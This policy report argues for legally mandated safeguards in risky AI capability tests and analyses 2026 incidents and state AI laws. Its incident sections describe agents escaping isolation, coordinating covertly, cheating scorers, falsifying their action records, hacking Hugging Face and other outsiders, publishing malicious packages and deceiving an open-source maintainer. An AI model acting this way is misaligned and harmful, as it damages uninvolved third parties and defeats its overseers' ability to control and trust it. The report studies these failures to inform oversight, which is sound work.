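# Mandatory Minimum Safeguards for Risky AI Tests

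## What a mandatory floor for risky AI tests is

A mandatory floor for AI tests is the minimum set of safeguards that the law requires of anyone who runs a certain kind of test on an AI model, whatever the tester's own policy says. These tests measure how much harm a model could do, for example whether it could break into a company's network. To measure this accurately, testers usually remove some of the protections that the public version has. The model therefore runs with the fewest restraints when its testers do not yet know how capable it is.

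In July 2026, AI models undergoing tests acted against people and organisations that had no part in those tests. The tests took place at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that no law at the time governed the security of models that companies run internally. A mandatory floor would fill part of that gap.

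### A simple test, and harder ones

A capability test measures what a model can enable someone to do, or can do by itself. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introductory series from a Washington think tank, distinguishes this from an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended. A model that follows a criminal's instructions is dangerous without being misaligned. The tests that matter most for a floor involve agents, which are models that carry out many steps on their own using tools such as a command line or a browser.

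Cybersecurity testers often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must exploit a deliberate weakness to recover a secret text, the flag. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, describe an easy one called Dynastic. The agent receives a scrambled message and the short program that scrambled it. The program moves each letter forward in the alphabet by its position in the message, counting from zero, so CAT becomes CBV. An agent that understands the program can write another that moves the letters back, and then submit the flag. Honarvar and colleagues limited each run (one attempt by a model at one task) to three submissions and 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Because a model's behaviour varies between runs, they repeated every version of every exercise five times.

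The files an agent starts with contain everything it needs for Dynastic, so a tester could cut its working environment off from the outside world without affecting the test. But exercises this easy reveal little about strong models. Honarvar and colleagues found three in one public collection that nearly all the models they tested, which were released in 2025, solved in every variant. Testers need harder tasks to find the limits of newer models. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that mimic real ones. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit software flaws, when its models reached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never before been answered correctly by any of the company's models.

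### Why testers remove protections

Developers use capability tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. If a test understates the model's ability, the safeguards will be too weak. Public versions of models often run behind classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous activity. If a tester leaves the classifiers on and the model fails a task, the tester cannot easily tell whether the model lacked the ability or a filter stopped it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, the company ran ExploitGym without its production classifiers to estimate maximum capability. A reduced-safeguard test is a test like this one, run without some of the public product's filters or monitoring.

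The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also commits signatories to test methods that minimise "under-elicitation", the failure to draw out everything a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), those methods must also match the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model. An attacker can use more computing power, add tools or retrain a model, so testers should try these things too.

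AISI's *Incident Report* says it opened its cyber ranges to the live internet because real attackers have internet access and because agents needed to download tools. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Removing the filters and opening the network are separate decisions, though accounts of the 2026 incidents sometimes conflate them. AISI did both. OpenAI removed the filters but meant to keep its agents off the internet, as did Irregular, a security firm that tests OpenAI's models, in capture-the-flag exercises that OpenAI described in August 2026. A mandatory floor covers what the agent can reach and who is watching it, because such rules leave the purpose of the test mostly intact, whereas requiring testers to keep every filter on would defeat it.

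### The four parts of the floor

The floor applies to a covered test, meaning any test or other run of a model within the law's scope. The floor's four parts are sandboxing, disconnection, monitoring and logging.

A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting other systems. The model usually runs elsewhere. In Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, the program that carries out the model's instructions runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* divides isolation into three parts: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the machine it runs on, and what the sandbox can reach over a network.

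The floor lists disconnection separately from sandboxing. Disconnection means that the test environment has no route to the internet or other outside systems, whether software or a physical separation (an air gap) blocks access. AISI's case shows why a drafter should require both. AISI found that no agent had tried to break out of its sandbox, but the agents reached outsiders over a connection that AISI had opened on purpose. The test would have met a legal requirement for only "a sandbox". OpenAI's environment had an indirect route to the internet, because agents could contact an internal service that supplied approved software, and that service could contact the internet. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, told Booth that an environment with such a connection was never truly sealed.

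Under a floor, monitoring means watching a run as it happens, with the power to block an action or stop the run. *Isolation Levels*, a guide to running tests from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, explains why isolation needs monitoring: "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." METR advises testers to pair isolation with a person who reviews the agent's actions live in high-risk runs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes isolation, in turn, as the backstop when monitoring fails. Neither AISI nor OpenAI caught its agents promptly. AISI's security team noticed the activity through general traffic monitoring on 28 July, three days after it began. OpenAI's agents had regained internet access eleven days before an alert exposed it.

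Logging means keeping a record complete enough for someone to reconstruct a run afterwards. After its first alarm, AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, using automated scanning and expert reading, and found unsanctioned actions in ten. It could not have made that count without records, and a regulator would depend on the same records.

This list is close to the definition of an AI sandbox in *AI Sandboxes* (2026), which requires isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. That definition excludes any environment that lacks a meaningful boundary or a way to collect evidence. The floor described here treats intervention as part of monitoring, because a monitor who cannot stop a run cannot protect people outside it.

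### What a floor is not

Developers already have safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, sets out how the company tracks three kinds of capabilities that could cause severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also announced more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power for monitoring. These are improvements, but they are voluntary, so OpenAI can reverse them and its competitors don't have to adopt them.

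A rule that only requires developers to publish a safety policy doesn't set what the policy must contain, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories' duties under the EU Code include keeping records, reporting serious incidents and, in some circumstances, publishing summaries of their safety frameworks.

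Incident reporting starts after something has gone wrong, and often only if it has gone very wrong. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubt that the Hugging Face breach clearly met the reporting thresholds in any of the three American state laws they examined.

Requiring approval before release is closer to a floor in legal force, but it applies at release rather than during testing. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would let the US government stop the release of a model it considered unsafe. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so this requirement would not have covered it. It might even lead to more testing with reduced safeguards, since regulators would want test results before deciding.

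The word "sandbox" is confusing here because lawyers use it to mean nearly the opposite. A regulatory sandbox is a legal scheme that relaxes rules for companies while they try out a product under supervision. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2015 and cites a count of 31 national schemes for AI. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up, and Utah can grant a company up to two years of relief from state rules. Singapore's "Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox" is a programme for developing shared tests, not a sealed computer. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* criticises the proposed US law as a mechanism for broad federal deregulation.

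A statute that sets a floor should therefore define "sandbox" as a technical environment. It should probably also specify whether a company in a regulatory sandbox can get a waiver from the floor.

### The case for a floor

The basic argument for a mandatory floor is that a developer learns something valuable about its product from a reduced-safeguard test, but if the agent gets out, part of the harm falls on people who did not agree to the test and probably did not know about it. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, according to Booth. Arnold and Llerena describe the intrusion as a real harm to "an uninvolved third party". Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), signed by dozens of civil-society groups, argues that these risks should not be "borne primarily by the public, downstream organizations,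 or critical infrastructure" and that voluntary commitments are not enough.

The public also benefits from accurate tests, but outsiders have not consented to being targets and have no practical way to prepare. In AISI's most serious case, the human maintainer of an open-source project refused the malicious code. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

AISI's experience also weakens the argument that good testers will handle safeguards themselves. AISI has no product to sell and specialises in this work, yet its judgement about internet access did not keep up with what the models could do. A floor would not have improved that judgement, but it could have required someone to justify the open connection before the test began. AISI now intends to require this of itself.

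### The case against

Critics can fairly object that rules will make tests less realistic. If a law forbids internet access that real attackers have, the test may understate what a model can do, which is the error that reduced-safeguard testing is meant to avoid. This objection applies to some tests more than others, and not at all to Dynastic. METR reports that most tasks run unchanged at its strict isolation level, although that level still lets a tester grant internet access. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges. The loss of realism seems likely to affect a fairly small group of difficult tests, which are also among the most informative.

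Rules may also make tests slower or rarer. METR reports a slowdown in one of its locked-down environments, where each program must wait for the system to record its start. When short programs ran one after another, about 35 ran per second, compared with about 410 in the open configuration. With 64 such sequences running in parallel, the difference disappeared, so the delay depends heavily on the workload.

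Legal exposure is harder to measure. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) argues that legal protection for good-faith researchers increases the scale, diversity and independence of testing. New liabilities would probably have the opposite effect, especially on small external evaluators. A law that makes testing more expensive without requiring it also gives developers an incentive to test less.

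The last objection is that any list of controls will soon be out of date. A list may be premature even now, because a tested protocol for evaluations with modified safeguards, covering containment, oversight, audit and stopping conditions, is still an open research problem according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Booth that people should prepare for a world in which even best practices are not good enough. This seems a strong argument against writing particular software into a statute, but it is a weaker one against requiring live monitoring. AISI lacked live monitoring, which by its own account could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

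### What a drafter has to decide

A drafter must first decide which tests the floor covers. A rule that covered every capture-the-flag exercise would burden thousands of harmless runs, but one limited to models awaiting release would exclude OpenAI's research prototype.

The drafter must next decide which controls to require and how precisely to specify them. Under AISI's toolkit, senior staff and technical leads decide the level of isolation case by case. A floor takes away some of that discretion, and the drafter has to say how much, including whether testers may ever give an agent internet access and on what conditions.

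Finally, someone has to check that developers comply. The logs that would prove compliance may also reveal trade secrets, unreleased capabilities and working attack methods. But a developer's written assurance is weak evidence, since the developer may apply a sound policy inconsistently. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that assessors work inside a company to examine whether it applies its own containment policies consistently. It notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports sandboxing only some of its internal agents.

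## How AI tests harmed or targeted outsiders in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each published a detailed account of tests in which agents acted against third parties, meaning people or organisations outside the test that had not agreed to take part. Most of the evidence comes from the testers, who hold the logs but have reputations to protect.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI began the runs that led to the break-in. It set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, each in its own sandbox, with no internet access and no approved way to contact the others. An internal service, Artifactory, supplied their software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95% of the attacking agents to OpenAI's research prototype and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers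 to the public. The test lacked the production classifiers, the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its commercial agents, and the second model that reviews those agents' riskier actions.

The isolation had failed before. During training runs in May, agents left notes for one another in Artifactory, and on 26 May some of them reached the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July agents had internet access again. Apart from that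 short gap, the block on internet access was unreliable from 26 May until OpenAI began shutting the tests down on 19 July.

An agent with an unsolvable task left a request for help in the rebuilt Artifactory, and other agents found it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Wijk and colleagues. The agents were looking for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out the correct answers to their tasks, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring program would check how they got those answers. Most of the attackers hoped to find out how the scorer worked by attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

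Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They took full control of at least one production machine, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging platform. They went from a single worker to broad access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* cites Hugging Face's forensic count of about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. One agent edited a private code repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live software.

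The attack also involved third parties other than Hugging Face. One agent took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider, and agents then used it as a base for the attack. Other agents stored stolen material in a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". OpenAI found no evidence of damage to that company's own systems, and Modal says that its platform remained secure. The Decoder, citing a further update from OpenAI, reports compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face.

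Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI got its own alert on 19 July, when agents were attacking its internal research systems, and connected this to the Hugging Face intrusion a day later.

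OpenAI says that agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and that it had not extended its product safeguards to all internal tests. It also identifies four faults in the models' behaviour: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. OpenAI admits that it missed warnings, though not consistently. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI wrote in its summary that the early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, but in its technical report only that they "could" have.

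For the outside review, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Their findings about the agents are the best available check on OpenAI's account, but the review was narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the review period as 7 to 13 July. The reviewers say the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all of their material dates from 7 July or later. They did not assess the earlier training runs, the effectiveness of the safeguards or OpenAI's handling of the warnings. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the reviewers say that, apart from the removals they note, it took out nothing important to their conclusions.

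The volume of material also weakened the review, because the reviewers had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model misled them. They also found that agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts. Every falsification they found was a small, obvious trial, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

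### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, and it described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The incidents involved six runs and three breached organisations, and four of the runs hit the same organisation.

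All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an external evaluator. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the machines were online without either company knowing. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse, though they kept their ordinary safety training.

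Anthropic considers the four runs by Claude Opus 4.7 the most serious in impact. Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real web domain. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, it attacked the real one. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack.

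In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 outside systems ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that routinely install new packages to check them. One vendor's scanner leaked credentials, which the model used to enter the vendor's live database.

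In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the company as real. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach at first had not detected anything.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of connected runs that its earlier search had missed. One contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it could not abort its task. This brought the total to four incidents and seven runs. The exercises had therefore been putting outsiders at risk for about six months before anyone noticed.

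Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic says it found no other cases of similar or worse severity. It has also agreed to an investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the incident dates and to employees who may share confidential information. Those terms are broader than the ones OpenAI set for its review.

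In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the evaluator Irregular says it normally checks that an invented company name doesn't match a real one, but in this case it missed a little-known domain. It says a few of its customers were affected. OpenAI was one of them. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about these cases, quotes OpenAI's statement that a model "exploited a real website" in an Irregular test after mistaking the site for part of the exercise.

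Irregular attributes the disclosures to a single test scenario and says they are not materially separate incidents. This explanation fits the company-name case but is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. Irregular has promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely, including when to allow internet access.

Morris's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* also lists models from Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among those that crossed intended boundaries during tests. The mention is brief and second-hand, so it is much weaker evidence than the testers' own accounts.

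### The AI Security Institute

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, both open to the internet. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which it could do as a trusted tester.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions beyond the limits of the test. Mythos 5 agents took 17 of them, and a GPT-5.6 Sol agent took the other two in a single run. Many of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so there were fewer than 19 separate events.

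That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. Another agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left.

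The attempts failed. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no real-world harm, although it says some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. The people involved still had to deal with an attack that a government body had unknowingly launched. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

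After its security team raised the alert on 28 July, AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. It gives four causes: the agents were persistent; the task was hard, and faulty prompts sometimes made it harder; the agents had open internet access without monitoring designed for the test; and their instructions didn't forbid using the internet in this way or deceiving people. AISI had thought models with alignment training didn't need such instructions. It is still unsure when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

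### The three cases compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Isolation intended** | Yes: no internet access, with software from an internal store | Yes: no internet access | Only from AISI's own systems; internet access was deliberate |
| **Isolation present** | Partly: agents reached the internet by an indirect route | No: the machines were online by mistake | Yes, as intended: the sandbox held and the internet was open |
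| **Safeguards removed** | Production classifiers, standing instructions and action review | Classifiers and the usual misuse monitoring | The developers' cyber classifiers |
| **Outsiders affected** | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, and a user of "Organization 1" | Three organisations in the July account, and others in the January incident found later | An open-source maintainer, other GitHub users and people who received messages |
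| **Who noticed first** | Hugging Face | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | AISI's security team |

All three testers had removed safeguards, so that alone cannot explain why the outcomes differed so much. Isolation varied more, but the test with the most elaborate barriers caused the most confirmed damage, and the one with deliberate internet access caused the least. Three cases are too few to support a general rule, and AISI admits that it was partly saved by alert strangers. OpenAI was also running far more agents, and they could pool their work.

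Both OpenAI and Anthropic would have met a law that required only that the tester intend to isolate the agent. Anthropic's mistake was much simpler to prevent than OpenAI's. Anthropic says that checking every internet path before the tests began would have helped expose the problem sooner. Such a check might not have found the flaws in Artifactory, which were unknown at the time. But OpenAI already knew in July that agents had misused the service and was still relying on it as part of the barrier.

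### Conditions that made trouble likelier

Unsolvable tasks are the clearest common factor. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Part of that gap probably exists because agents that solve their tasks have no reason to ask for help. But Wijk and colleagues also conclude from the transcripts that impossible tasks led agents to search widely for ways to cheat, which led them to Artifactory and then to one another. OpenAI had asked the reviewers to consider whether the test itself contributed.

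OpenAI's models had never solved 22% of the tasks, but that figure is not a count of the impossible ones. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI's figure may be lower because its scorer accepted correct answers however the agent had reached them. Either way, OpenAI was giving agents many tasks with no legitimate solution and no easy way to stop.

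The other cases follow this pattern less closely. Two of Anthropic's first three incidents began when a model had difficulty reaching its simulated target, and the January incident followed a failed attempt to abort the task. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. But AISI also saw agents misbehave when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so fixing the tasks would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

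The risk grew as agents worked for longer. OpenAI gave some of the agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow, to find the limits of their ability, and the agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. Anthropic's incidents occurred in runs that each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Irregular says that its incidents usually came late, often hundreds of steps into a run. A short trial of a test could easily miss this behaviour.

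Instructions mattered too, although their effect is harder to determine. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents told the model which systems it was allowed to attack. ExploitGym's prompts told agents to use only the intended flaw, but agents put enormous effort into getting around that restriction. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate of compromise by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that testers can lower the risk considerably while leaving the classifiers off.

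Anthropic's experiments show that an instruction can quickly become less effective. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run shortly before it took harmful actions and inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's own recent activity outweighs earlier instructions.

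### Misbehaving models or badly built tests

Anthropic has defended both explanations. In July it called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. The models had been told that nothing outside the test was real, so they treated real companies as fictional. On this view, the people who built and checked the test were at fault.

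Irregular also doubts that the incident shows anything notable about any particular model, because the real domain lacked several common security protections and models from more than one developer attacked it. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the OpenAI and Anthropic cases suggest that the models were still trying to complete their assigned tests and had no independent goals.

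The strongest criticism of the tests concerns why outsiders were exposed at all. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened if the machines had been offline as intended. OpenAI's decisions also look poor in hindsight. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argues in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) that OpenAI assessed the model's intent only once, at the start of the test. He thinks testers should reassess a long run whenever the agent gains a new capability.

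In September, however, Anthropic revised its view, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now says the models' reasoning was biased, in that they read the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and that they were reckless, in that they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

The evidence for biased reasoning comes mostly from Mythos 5. Researchers took the responses the model had received from outside systems during the PyPI run and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of it. The copies classified 79% of the responses as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its steps. It could apparently recognise the real internet but rarely did so once it had committed to a plan.

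A second experiment tested whether the model would have acted differently if it had recognised that the system was real. Researchers returned to the point where the model was about to upload the package and added stronger signs that the system was real. The share of continuations in which the model remarked that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead anyway stayed at about 45%. The model stopped using the original route only when told outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of cases. Anthropic cautions that edited transcripts imperfectly reproduce the real situation and that it relied on AI models to grade many of the results.

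These results seriously weaken the July explanation for Mythos 5. They count less against Opus 4.7, which attacked far less often when the reruns contained clues that no one had authorised the attack. The internal research model looks worse than it first did, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic had presented the model's original decision to stop as an encouraging sign.

AISI's case is also hard to blame on the test alone, because models behaved differently under broadly similar conditions. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. The gap is large, although the comparison is imperfect because faulty prompts may have affected some models more than others.

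At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway. They did so because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. OpenAI quotes a few that refused, including one that wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". The refusals show that the test did not force agents to attack, but they were too rare to protect anyone.

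The two explanations overlap in OpenAI's training. On 8 May an agent was given a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach, so it attacked Artifactory. In other training tasks, agents were rewarded when they got around a broken set-up, which made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research prototype. Badly built tasks had therefore helped to produce the model's bad behaviour before OpenAI placed it in a test that was also badly built.

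Faults in the tests are the more practical target for a legal minimum, because an inspector can check whether a machine is online or a task has a solution, while nobody can yet certify that a model will behave well when the barriers fail. Anthropic's checks before release did not lead it to expect misconduct this severe. In a later simulation where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. That was true in the experiment, but Mythos 5 had also stated that its surroundings were simulated before it attacked a real company.

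## What existing laws and pending bills require of AI testing

Neither the three American state laws on advanced AI nor the EU's AI Act specifies how a developer must isolate or monitor a model during testing before release. The state laws come closest, because they require a developer to follow its own published policy. Members of Congress have proposed audits, incident reports and emergency shutdown powers, and one wants to write containment rules into a bill.

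### The three state laws

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It took effect in January 2026, according to a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, but SB 315's main duties do not begin until 2028.

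All three cover "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

**California.** The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, such as the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and risk from internal use, including risks "resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

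That second subject fits what happened at OpenAI fairly well, but SB 53 only requires the developer to have an approach to it. The approach doesn't have to include a sandbox, a block on internet access or anyone watching the run. A developer could probably comply by writing that its staff decide case by case.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If a company's framework promises to run hacking tests offline, the state can enforce that promise. This gives voluntary policies legal force, but the state has less to enforce against a company that promises little. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

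The framework also has a narrow subject, catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A break-in at one company usually causes far less harm than that. A developer could therefore write a thorough framework that omits protections for ordinary third parties.

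Other duties depend on release. A developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. But "deploy" excludes giving a model to someone else "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. A developer would therefore not have to publish a report before giving a model to Irregular or AISI for testing, or for a research prototype that stays in-house, like OpenAI's. The framework duty still applies to unreleased models if their training passed the computing threshold.

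Large developers must also send the state a summary "of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, normally every three months. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and no law sets a minimum for those assessments, it has a reason to do fewer of them or do them less carefully.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten subjects in slightly firmer words. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. An official could more easily reject a vague document under this wording, but the act still doesn't require any particular safeguard.

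According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Act on 27 March 2026, and it lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules. That office could plausibly require developers to describe how they contain their tests. It probably couldn't require them to use a sandbox, since its power is to implement the Act's existing provisions, and the additions mentioned in the Act concern reporting and publication.

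**Illinois.** The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* returns to California's word "approaches". It adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor must report whether the developer "has substantially complied" with its duties and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

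An auditor could therefore discover that staff had ignored a written isolation policy, but would have much less to enforce if the company had no such policy. The audit requirement at least shows that legislators will accept outside inspection of AI companies. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

All three laws define a frontier developer as someone who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model. An external evaluator that only tests other companies' models falls outside the definition. This is a large omission, because two of the three sets of incidents in 2026 happened in tests that an outside body had built or run.

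### Why the Hugging Face breach may not have been reportable

All three state laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define as an event that fits at least one of the same four categories.

Three of the categories require actual harm. One covers access to a model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". Another covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", so the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion applies again. The third covers loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, and no published account puts the damage near $1 billion. These categories therefore would not apply even if everyone agreed that OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

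The last category covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring" the developer has in place, even if no injury or damage results. But the model must have done so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena analyzed the wording in July 2026, before OpenAI's technical report and the outside review had appeared, so some of the evidence is now stronger.

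**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test by cheating, which looks like deception. But Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is hard to define when it depends on an AI agent's intentions. The agents may have just used every means available, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide this. The falsified records that outside reviewers later found strengthen the case for reporting, although they were only small, obvious trials.

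**Subverting controls or monitoring.** This part is probably the easiest to establish, because OpenAI had tried to block internet access and the agents restored it for themselves. A defence lawyer could still argue that "to subvert" requires subversion to be the purpose. Most of the attackers were trying to learn how the scoring program worked, and defeated OpenAI's controls in order to do that.

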